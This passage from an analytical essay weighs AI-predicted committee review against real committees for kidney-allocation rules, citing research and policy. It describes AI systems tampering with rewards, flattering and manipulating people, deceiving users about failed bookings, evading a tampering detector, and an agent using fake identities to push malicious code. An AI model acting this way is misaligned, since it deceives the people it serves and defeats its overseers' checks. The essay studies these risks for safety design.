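AI groups can also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), each AI participant started from a real person's first answer to a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% and 95.6% of the AI groups in two modes of the same model. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance showed a larger gap.

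Agreement was also a poor sign of being right. When the researcher replaced the puzzle's familiar symbols with ordinary words, the AI groups in reasoning mode still nearly always agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

AI participants drifted apart in Flechtner's study, where they began with nearly the same views and so had little left to agree on. In Shao's study, they began with different answers to a question that has a correct one and agreed too much, but they converged too little on a subjective task. Because the error can go either way, a transplant service could not correct for it by assuming that a real committee would be more divided than a simulated one.

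### Where each test falls short

The table compares the main studies on the two conditions for a convincing test.

| Study | Did people discuss the question first? | Could the AI have seen the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | No | No, the individual answers were private |
| Peng and colleagues | No | No, the studies were new |
| Tessler and colleagues | No, they only exchanged views through the AI | No, the rankings were new |
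| Sahu and colleagues | Yes, in peer review | Possibly |
| *AI as UNHRC decision-maker* | Yes, in a selection panel | Yes, and some models remembered it |
| Shao | Yes, but the puzzle has a correct answer | Possibly, the discussions have been public since 2023 |
| Jang and colleagues | Yes, for three days | Yes, and all six models knew it |

The studies used either new answers without discussion or real discussions of old cases. None forecast the decisions of an ethics committee, which would be closer to the kidney rule than peer review is.

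Researchers could close this gap with a blind test at the next deliberative poll. They would give the AI the briefing materials and interviews with the participants beforehand, then have it predict the participants' views after deliberation. Its forecast would have to be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes their mind, which was the better predictor in the Shin-Kori case.

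## Whether a real committee or a predicted one is easier to manipulate

A predictor that passed such a test would accurately forecast real verdicts, including any that someone got by misleading the committee members. Even so, Steiner thought predicted review was safer than human control in the physical world.

But a predictor is physical too, because it runs on a computer that someone can break into. Steiner's claim makes more sense as a point about incentives. An AI that needs the approval of real people can gain by changing them, but it has nothing to gain from this if it acts on a forecast of how they would vote without its influence.

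### What an AI gains by influencing the committee

Imagine that developers reward an AI whenever the real kidney committee approves one of its rules. They hope it will earn the reward like this, where each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

AI's actions → quality of the rule → committee's verdict → reward

But there is a second path:

AI's actions → members' beliefs and feelings → committee's verdict → reward

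The AI could take this path by befriending undecided members in the weeks before the vote. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams like these to work out when an AI has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. An incentive here means that interference would increase the reward, so a capable enough AI might learn to interfere even without any wish to manipulate people. The AI can use something to increase its reward only if that thing lies on a path from the AI's actions to the reward, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

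Predicted review can remove the second path. Suppose the reward depends on how the committee would have voted if the AI had never contacted its members:

AI's actions → real members' beliefs and feelings

uninfluenced members' beliefs and feelings → forecast verdict → reward

The forecast still depends on the rule the AI proposes, but no longer on the real members. Everitt and colleagues call their version of this a counterfactual reward function. The AI judges its plans by the standard people would have set if the AI had followed some fixed, harmless policy.

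In their example, a software agent on a small grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent starts with a faulty reward that favors rocks. A user will correct the reward if the agent visits them, but the agent can also change the reward by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives will make both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collect both. An agent with the counterfactual version works out what the reward would have been if it had gone straight to the user, and collects diamonds.

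This protection depends on assumptions that a real service might violate. The forecast must not affect the world except through what the AI does. If hospitals read it and start preparing for the new rule, the AI may have an incentive to influence the forecast. The predictor also needs enough information about how people form opinions to predict what they would think in a world that never happened. And the AI still has an incentive to learn more about people's views, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this could lead it to interrogate people forcefully.

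An AI that ignores the real members may also ignore corrections that a hypothetical committee would not make. Suppose the service adopts the AI's rule, and a year later the members see that it has shut out many patients with diabetes. They would now reject it. A hypothetical committee that the AI has never affected would not have seen this result, so the AI would still predict approval. The forecast should leave out the AI's pressure on the members but include what they have learned from its results, and someone has to decide how to separate the two.

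### Asking about one action while taking another

A real committee can get some of the same protection. The simplest way is to have it judge each proposed action before the AI carries it out, so that the action cannot affect the verdict. But the AI then has to wait for every answer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to avoid this delay, called *decoupled approval*. The AI picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one, asks people about the other, and learns only from their answer.

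Suppose an AI can either write an honest report for the committee or send its members flattering messages. The report deserves a score of 6 and the flattery a score of 2, but flattered members rate everything 5 points higher.

| What the AI has just done | Score for the report | Score for the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the report | 6 | 2 |
| Flattered the members | 11 | 7 |

In ordinary training, people rate only what the AI has just done, so the AI compares a 6 for the report with a 7 for flattery and learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, people may rate either action, whichever one the AI took, and the report scores 4 points more than flattery in both rows. Flattering people still raises all the scores, but it no longer makes flattery look like the better choice.

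Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent received feedback through movable blocks, so it could raise its apparent score by disturbing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

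Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of single actions. An agent that learns this way doesn't plan ahead to create chances to tamper, though it still takes those it comes across. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Agents trained with a second version of the method did less well, tampering in 12% of episodes. Software gave the approval in all these tests, so they don't show how real people would respond.

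The mathematical guarantee also assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount, so it does not cover what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise only their own scores. A campaign for one kidney rule is an example, because it makes the members like that rule and not rules in general. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it. An AI whose job is to write proposals would take such actions often, since nearly every proposal includes arguments in its own favor.

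### Other ways to influence the verdict

Besides the AI, a hospital, a drug company or a minister may have something to gain from a particular kidney rule, and each could try several ways to get it adopted.

| Method | Real committee | Predicted committee |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on members | Outsiders or the AI can bribe, threaten or befriend them | Pressure on real people has no effect if the forecast leaves it out |
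| Selective information | Members can notice gaps and ask for more | Simulated members depend on what the predictor knows and supplies |
| Persuasive wording | Can sway the members | Can sway the forecast just as much, and the AI can test thousands of versions |
| Errors in the predictor | Do not affect the vote | Can make a bad proposal look popular |
| Interference with data or code | Can corrupt the briefing or the vote count | Can corrupt every verdict at once |
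| Capture by whoever runs the review | The organizer can pick friendly members, but outsiders can see who they are | The organizer can change the imagined committee in private |

A predicted committee's clearest advantage is that it is harder to influence by pressuring members, but this protection is incomplete. If the predictor learned from the verdicts of committees that a patients' group had lobbied, it may predict verdicts as if the lobbying were still going on. Someone would have to find the affected verdicts and correct for them.

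The harm from interference depends mainly on its scale. If a health service has 20 committees, bribing one affects about a twentieth of the reviewed cases, while altering the predictor could affect a million decisions a day. But one program is easier to guard than 240 committee members. The service can keep a protected copy, record every change and rerun old cases to see whether the predictions have shifted. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable AI may find a way around most defenses.

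I worry most about capture when the review is predicted, because the organizer can rerun the forecast without anyone knowing. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to describe the imagined committee, each with an independent 40% chance of producing a forecast in favor of the rule. An organizer who tries all five has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one favorable forecast to publish. With real review, nobody could convene five national committees in secret. The prediction service could reduce this risk by publishing the description beforehand and having an outside body record every run.

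### How easily AI can persuade people

AI is now very good at persuading people, which makes a real committee easier to manipulate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

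Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

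Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A transplant service could therefore have someone check an AI's claims before its committee sees them. It could also limit how much the AI may send, because a busy member can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

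Persuasion also affected behavior. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The fading is less reassuring for a committee, because its decision can outlast the persuasion. If an AI persuades the members to approve a kidney rule, the rule may still be in force after they have gone back to their old opinions.

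The participants were strangers to their partners, and a typical policy conversation lasted only 14 minutes. Committee members have two days and can question each other, so they may be harder to mislead. But a few persuaded members may also help persuade the rest. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger.

### An agent that pressed for approval

An incident in July 2026 shows how an AI can pressure people outside an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed it the following month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a test of hacking ability took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The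 agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reports that a bystander, a computer science student, noticed the attempt and posted a warning, which two accounts run by the agent then disputed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that he began to doubt his conclusion but confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment. With the student's help, the maintainer refused the request and closed it for security reasons.

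AISI had made this behavior easier than usual. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the institute had switched off some safeguards and given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at the tests, with no known harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

The incident shows that an AI can seek approval dishonestly even when it isn't rewarded for getting it. This agent needed the maintainer's approval to complete a hacking task. The student could help because the exchange was public and he could test the code. Bystanders can't do the same for a predicted committee unless someone outside can inspect its records. A kidney committee has bystanders, but they can't settle whether a rule is fair by running it on a computer.

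### Training an AI on people's approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how manipulation can develop during training. They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it to get a thumbs-up from users. In one setting, where a booking failed but the user could not see the error, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to react badly when it reported the failure. In another, it learned to encourage harmful plans that users wanted it to support.

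The researchers then made only some users easy to manipulate. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their background information. It manipulated them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. If each member of a twelve-person committee has a 2% chance of being this vulnerable, there is about a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) that at least one is. One manipulated member could decide a close vote, and an average over all members might not reveal the problem.

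Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data sometimes reduced the manipulation, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler forms of it. The chatbot often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, much of that reasoning justified the behavior that training had rewarded. A committee might therefore read an AI's explanation and still not realize that the AI was manipulating them.

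Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users, so their experiment is relevant to predicted review too. Although the approval came from software, the chatbot still learned to manipulate, because the simulated users responded to what it wrote.

Later research has looked at a milder problem, *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI to flatter people and agree with them. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around people's well-being, points out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an evaluation of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. An AI like that could tell the surgeon on the kidney committee that she is right, then say the same to the patient who disagrees with her.

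Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, which can reward agreement. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that it arises mostly in earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. If that is right, Steiner's solution may leave much of the problem in place, because an AI that gains nothing from flattering people could still do it if it learned to write that way.

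### Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts

Predicted review can also go wrong without manipulation. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts of the kidney rule, and all of them deserve a score of 0.5 out of 1. The predictor is right on average, but its errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of its forecasts fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The AI picks the draft with the highest forecast.

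| Number of drafts | Highest forecast, on average | Score the draft deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. With 1,000 drafts, the highest error is usually a little over three standard deviations, so the highest forecast is around 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.82. A service that adopted any rule with a forecast above 0.8 would probably adopt that draft, although it is no better than the other 999.

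Searching is still useful when some drafts really are better than others. If the scores they deserve vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner's forecast averages 0.86 and the score it deserves averages 0.57. That is better than the 0.5 expected from a random choice, but far below the forecast. If the service knows how much the drafts and the errors vary, it can correct the forecast. Here it should count only a fifth of the forecast's excess over 0.5, because real differences between drafts account for a fifth of the variance in forecasts (0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.1²)).

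The correction assumes that large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. But a few drafts might get wildly wrong scores because of some weakness in the predictor. Such drafts may be too rare to appear in a random test, yet a search for the highest score will tend to find them.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this kind of problem in 2022. They used a large model in place of human raters, trained smaller models to predict its scores, and then optimized a chatbot's answers for the predicted scores. The large model's scores rose at first, but with more optimization they fell while the predicted scores kept rising. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues, whom *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites, showed mathematically how optimizing for a learned reward can amplify biases in people's preferences.

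Uesato and colleagues found something similar when they trained a detector to recognize tampering. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalized a new agent whenever the detector flagged tampering. That agent eventually found a form of tampering the detector missed, and it tampered undetected in 46% of all episodes. A predictor could likewise do very well in a blind test on ordinary proposals and fail on the ones an AI selects for their high scores.

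A vote by a real committee on the winning draft can catch many of these errors, because the members don't share the predictor's random mistakes and have no reason to overrate the same draft. But the check is weaker if part of the error comes from persuasive wording that works on people too. Suppose such wording accounts for half the variance of the error in the original example, and the predictor's own mistakes for the other half. On average, each then contributes half of the winner's excess of 0.32, so a real committee would score the draft at about 0.66 when it deserves 0.5.

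### When the proposal itself is misleading

This is the main weakness in Steiner's claim about manipulation. His committee function takes the proposal as an input, and the AI writes the proposal. If a misleading sentence would win over the real committee, an accurate forecast will also predict approval. The AI may have no way to influence the members and still have this path to its reward:

AI's actions → wording of the proposal → forecast verdict → reward

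Nobody can completely prevent an AI from manipulating a committee through its proposal, because the committee has to read the proposal to judge it. Predicted review may make the problem worse, because the AI can privately test thousands of versions of the kidney rule on the predicted committee and keep the most persuasive, while a real committee might see only one.

One answer is to predict what the committee would decide after much longer deliberation, such as a year. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that most of the effect of a persuasive conversation would have worn off by then. But in the chatbot experiment on moral values, the effect was larger after two weeks, and people can also forget good arguments. Hardly any real committees have deliberated for a year, so the forecast would also be very hard to check.

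Another answer is to give the simulated committee opposing briefs, with a second AI writing the case against the rule and earning its reward when the committee rejects it. This should work well when a misleading claim is easier to expose than to defend. It will work less well if the members can't tell which side's claims are true, as in the persuasion experiments. Opposing briefs can stop one side from dominating without leading the committee to the right answer. When Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers arguments for both verdicts, accuracy did not improve.

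The service could also separate the rule from the sales pitch by having the AI submit a formula for ranking patients and having several independent writers describe what it does. In the example where wording caused half the variance, wording errors had a standard deviation of about 0.07. Averaging the forecasts over ten independently written descriptions would reduce that to about 0.02. This approach suits a formula but is harder to apply to an AI's constitution, where the wording is much of what people have to judge.

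Everitt and colleagues discuss the more ambitious possibility of basing the reward on what the AI itself believes about the world. For the kidney rule, the simulated committee would ignore the AI's pitch and judge the results the AI actually expects, such as how many patients would die while waiting. The AI would then gain nothing by describing those results misleadingly. But people would have to read the AI's beliefs correctly from inside the model. If they couldn't, the AI could learn to represent bad results so that people mistake them for good ones.

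A real committee can also use most of these methods, including opposing briefs and independent descriptions. Predicted review makes them easier to repeat, just as it makes it easier to repeat a review with different briefings. Steiner's advice to avoid unfamiliar situations could also help, by having the AI treat proposals with unusually high scores as suspect.

### If the AI doesn't follow the forecast

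All of this assumes that the AI acts on the verdict it predicts. As Bridgers warned, a deceptive AI might not. It could know that the committee would reject a plan and carry it out anyway, or report a false forecast. Everitt and colleagues leave this problem aside because they analyze the objective developers give an AI, not whether training might produce an AI that pursues a different one.

A deceptive AI has more freedom if it alone writes the proposal, forecasts the verdict and acts on it. With a real committee, it controls the proposal but not the vote. It can still lie to the members about survival rates, but they can ask a surgeon or request the original data. Predicted review would have a similar safeguard only if a separate organization ran the predictor and checked the facts. A predictor built from the same model as the AI would be a poor choice, since both might have the same hidden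 problem.

Using both kinds of committee may protect the service best. A real committee can catch many of the predictor's mistakes, and lobbying its members would not help a draft rule that the predictor had already rejected. A misleading description of the rule could still get past both, so the committee should hear from someone who has examined the rule and opposes it.

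## Whether an accurate prediction has the authority of a real decision

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. It predicts that the twelve members of the kidney committee would approve the new rule, so the transplant service cancels their meeting and applies the rule. A 68-year-old who has waited six years drops from 40th to 190th on the list and asks who decided this. Nobody did, although the committee would have approved the rule if it had met.

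### What a hypothetical agreement lacks

Philosophers know this problem from debates about the social contract. John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and ambitions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", so it gives no independent reason to enforce its terms.

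An actual agreement is a strong reason to hold someone to its terms, even if she misjudged her own interests when she signed it. Dworkin contrasts this with a poker game in which two players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One suggests abandoning the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to this before the game, but that doesn't commit him to it now. It only indicates that abandoning the hand is fair, which the first player could argue without mentioning any agreement.

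If the kidney committee votes for the rule, a hospital that thinks the rule is a mistake still has a reason to follow it. If an AI only forecasts the vote, the service can tell the hospital why the members would have approved the rule. But if the hospital has a good answer to those reasons, the service can give it no other reason to follow the rule.

Forecasts also go out of date in a way that votes do not. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, if the committee would have approved a rule in January but new survival data would lead it to reject the rule in June, the January forecast is no reason to apply the rule in June. If the committee had actually approved the rule in January, the rule would normally stay in force until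 the committee repealed it.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted". That man would be consenting to his own treatment, so his case differs from a perfect forecast of today's committee, although the forecast concerns the same people, day and question as a real meeting would. Even if the committee members lost nothing when the service canceled their meeting, Dworkin's example doesn't answer the 68-year-old, who did lose something.

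### Giving a forecast real authority

The 68-year-old would not have consented under real review either, but the committee's vote binds him because the service gave the committee the power to decide. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection does not affect theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles, because most moral duties do not depend on actual consent. For example, the duty not to harm others applies even to people who never agreed to it. A kidney rule is different if several rules would be morally acceptable, because someone with the power to choose then has to pick one.

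Stark also distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent to something that may never happen. Someone who promises a friend a lift in case the friend's car isn't repaired in time has actually consented. The committee could likewise vote to let the service act on minor amendments whenever the AI forecasts that at least ten of the twelve members would approve. Those amendments would have the authority of a real decision, even though the members never discussed them. But the members have to cast that first vote themselves. If the AI only forecast that they would delegate the power, the service would be relying on a forecast to establish that forecasts have authority.

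Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes two things people may want when they want autonomy: *non-alienation*, which is roughly living in line with one's own deepest values, and *sovereignty*, which is having the final say. A perfect forecast could give the committee's members a rule they would recognize as their own, but they would not have had the final say on it. According to Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms*, Jürgen Habermas held that law gets its legitimacy from the democratic procedure that actually produces it, and he criticized Rawls for relying on hypothetical deliberation. A parliament could still vote to let a forecast decide some questions, and on Habermas's view that vote would matter more than the forecast's accuracy.

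### Questioning and replacing the people who decide

Patients can ask a real committee to explain its decision, and the service can replace members who decide badly. A perfect predictor could produce the explanation that the surgeon on the committee would have given, perhaps word for word, but nobody can remove a simulated surgeon from her post or hold her responsible for the result. Whoever chose to act on the prediction is responsible, so the service should name an official who adopts each rule and has to defend it without blaming the committee.

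Real committees are often hard to hold to account too. In *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) write that the committees that approve research on people interpret the same regulations differently. Many don't give researchers adequate reasons for their decisions, and they often lack good records of past ones. The paper proposes training AI on each committee's records to screen applications and check for consistency, while people make the final decisions. It also warns that members may stop thinking hard about the ethics if an AI seems to have done the work already. A perfect predictor would not solve this problem, because if the members' judgment got worse, it would accurately predict their worse decisions.

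A meeting can also change the minds of the people who attend it. Suppose the surgeon would arrive in favor of the rule, hear a patient describe six years on dialysis, and vote against it. The forecast accounts for her change of mind, but if it replaces the meeting, she never hears the patient and keeps her old opinion.

This difference can grow over time. If the AI simulates a committee that remembers its earlier meetings, then after 50 meetings it is following the views of simulated people who have been through 50 debates, views that perhaps no real person holds. If it starts again from the real members each time, the simulated committee never learns from earlier cases.

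### Predicting people's votes or judging their interests

Bridgers's worry about AI paternalism applies to an AI that predicts what better-informed committee members would say and acts on that prediction when the real members disagree. A perfect forecast of the actual committee does not raise this worry, because it does not overrule the members' judgment about the rule.

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested a similar difference. In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people she represents would, and a *trustee* uses her own judgment about what is good for them. They invented 100 American voters and asked four language models to vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how each option would affect the voter in the short and long term, then chose the option with the higher weighted total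 of those effects.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes moved toward the models' own opinions. With GPT-4o, support for more immigration rose from 66% to 98%, and support for universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%. On questions with a strong expert consensus, such as the safety of genetically modified food, the trustees' votes generally moved toward the experts. This is limited evidence of good judgment, because the models already agreed with the experts when they answered for themselves, so the same shift toward the models' own opinions could explain both results. Tariffs were an exception to the movement toward experts. Economists broadly favor free trade, but with Claude Sonnet, support for higher tariffs rose from 63% to 99%.

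The voters were fictional, so the experiment cannot show whether a trustee would serve real people better. It does suggest that an AI asked to decide what is best for a committee may replace the members' values with its own.

### Why a forecast might be enough

Someone who mainly wants good decisions may think that little is lost if an accurate prediction replaces the meeting. On this view, a kidney committee exists to prevent bad rules, and a patient harmed by a bad rule gets little comfort from knowing that twelve people voted for it.

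In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) makes a similar case about courts. American civil procedure almost always puts accuracy first, so the argument for AI judges becomes much stronger if they are more accurate than human ones. One of his proposals, an AI judge that replicates the decision most qualified human judges would reach, is close to predicted review.

The argument relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a large panel is more likely to be right than any one judge. When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of a 101-judge panel about 98%. No court could assign 101 judges to every case, but an AI could predict how they would vote.

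The theorem applies only when there is a right answer that does not depend on the vote, so it is more useful for the committee's disputes about survival rates than for its disputes about fairness. It also helps much less when the judges share the same mistakes. Hasday also notes that scholars disagree sharply about whether taking part in a legal process has value apart from its outcome.

A forecast can also include the views of people who would otherwise have no say. Real committees have little time, and their members are often unlike the people their decisions affect. A patient who needs dialysis three times a week may be unable to spend two full days in a meeting, and a service could never bring together everyone on its list. If nobody would otherwise ask these patients anything, an accurate prediction of their views is a clear improvement. The benefit is less clear if the service uses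 the prediction as an excuse to stop inviting patients who could attend.

### Approximating an agreement

*Contractualism* is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone a decision affects would meet and negotiate, but that is rarely possible. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI should approximate such agreements, putting in more effort when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual. The AI could follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or bring real people together.

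One version of the proposal chooses the method with the highest expected value of

(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*

Each Δ*u* is one person's gain compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of the method. Multiplying the gains favors agreements that benefit everyone. If one kidney rule gives younger patients a gain of 8 and older patients a gain of 1, the product is 8. A rule that gives each group 4 has a product of 16, so it ranks higher even though its total gain is smaller.

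The result depends on what "no agreement" means. If it means keeping the present rule, older patients would lose from the AI's proposal and would not agree to it. If it means having no shared transplant list, both groups might gain from it. Predicting the outcome of the negotiation can't establish which comparison is fair.

Whether people actually meet depends on the costs, because the AI chooses the option with the highest benefit minus cost. Suppose the existing rule would produce a benefit of 10 at a cost of 1, a simulated negotiation 15 at a cost of 2, and a real one 16 at a cost of 6. Subtracting the costs leaves 9, 13 and 10, so the AI simulates. If the simulation were perfect, its benefit would also be 16, and the AI would never choose the real negotiation because it costs more.

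In the formula, a meeting therefore counts only as a resource-intensive way to find a good agreement, and its authority has no weight. Yet Levine and colleagues also write that actual bargaining is particularly crucial in new situations where many parties need a definitive agreement. One reason, following Dworkin's argument, is that only an actual agreement binds the parties.

The researchers tested the approach on 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In one case, the agent can't reach the colleague who owns a protected file and must decide whether to open it without permission. Simulating a negotiation gave nearly perfect accuracy but used the most computation. Following rules used little computation but often gave the wrong answer in the harder cases. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between. But the researchers wrote the correct answers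 themselves, so the test measured whether the models' answers matched theirs, not whether real colleagues would have consented.

They also suggest that AI debaters could represent the different parties and negotiate a bargain, which a human committee would then accept or reject. For the kidney rule, this would let AI search for a compromise without giving it the final decision.

### Predicting what a patient would want

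Medicine has had a similar debate for almost 20 years, about whether a prediction can stand in for a patient's own decision. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. She survives with a severe brain injury and, six months later, is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially.

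In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient should use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a separate moral claim that others should follow that choice. Even a perfect prediction would settle only the factual question.

When it is medically unclear which treatment is best, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance. In 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reported that a simple prediction from population data was as accurate as relatives. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a full *patient preference predictor*. It would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to estimate what a patient of a given age,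 sex and background would want.

Critics objected that predicting a patient's choice from what similar people want fails to respect her autonomy even when the prediction is right, because it ignores her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized predictor, a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and answers to questions about her values. They also replied that doctors accept a relative's report of what the patient wanted even if the relative doesn't know why she wanted it, so it would be unfair to set a higher standard for a model's prediction.

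Another objection is that people may care how others reach a decision as well as what they decide. A patient might not want an algorithm to infer her wishes from her social media posts, however accurate it was. Earp and colleagues would make the tool voluntary and let people choose in advance what data it uses and how much weight its predictions get. Some patients may want their family to decide, but in research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of participants still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

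In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that doctors and relatives should read anything relevant the patient wrote, in context, instead of relying on a model's version of it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model's prediction is based on what other people tend to want, though it appears to be her own view. Marchegiani proposes an AI that finds the patient's own statements and shows them with their dates and sources. A transplant service could do the same with its committee's past remarks, so that the members could confirm or retract them.

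*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team's early prototype, which used somewhat different methods, predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, at least as good as typical estimates for relatives. Researchers can test such tools on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases, but they can't ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction is right. Earp and colleagues want the tool to inform relatives and doctors, usually alongside other evidence. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues that even then, a prediction only reconstructs what a patient probably wants and does not express her will.

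### When the committee can simply be asked

The medical case for prediction depends on the patient being unable to answer. If a doctor could safely wake her and ask but consulted the predictor instead, she could reasonably object even if the prediction was right. A transplant service can usually ask its committee. The committee also decides for thousands of other people, whereas the patient's choice mainly concerns her own body.

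The parallel is closer in an emergency. Suppose a kidney becomes available at 3 a.m., the rules don't cover an unusual conflict between two patients, and the organ won't last until the committee can meet. A forecast of the committee's verdict may be the best guide for whoever has to decide. The committee can't undo the transplant, but it can review the case the following week and change the rule for future patients.

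*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* (2020) points out that people often change their minds about life-sustaining treatment, especially if they have not put their wishes in an advance directive. Unlike an incapacitated patient, committee members can say that they have changed their minds, as long as someone gives them the chance.

### What European law requires

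Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. In law, a natural person is a human being rather than a company or other organization. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and in August 2027 for those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second. An AI that ranks individual patients for treatment could well count as high-risk, depending on its exact use, but one that only drafts a rule for a committee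 to vote on might not.

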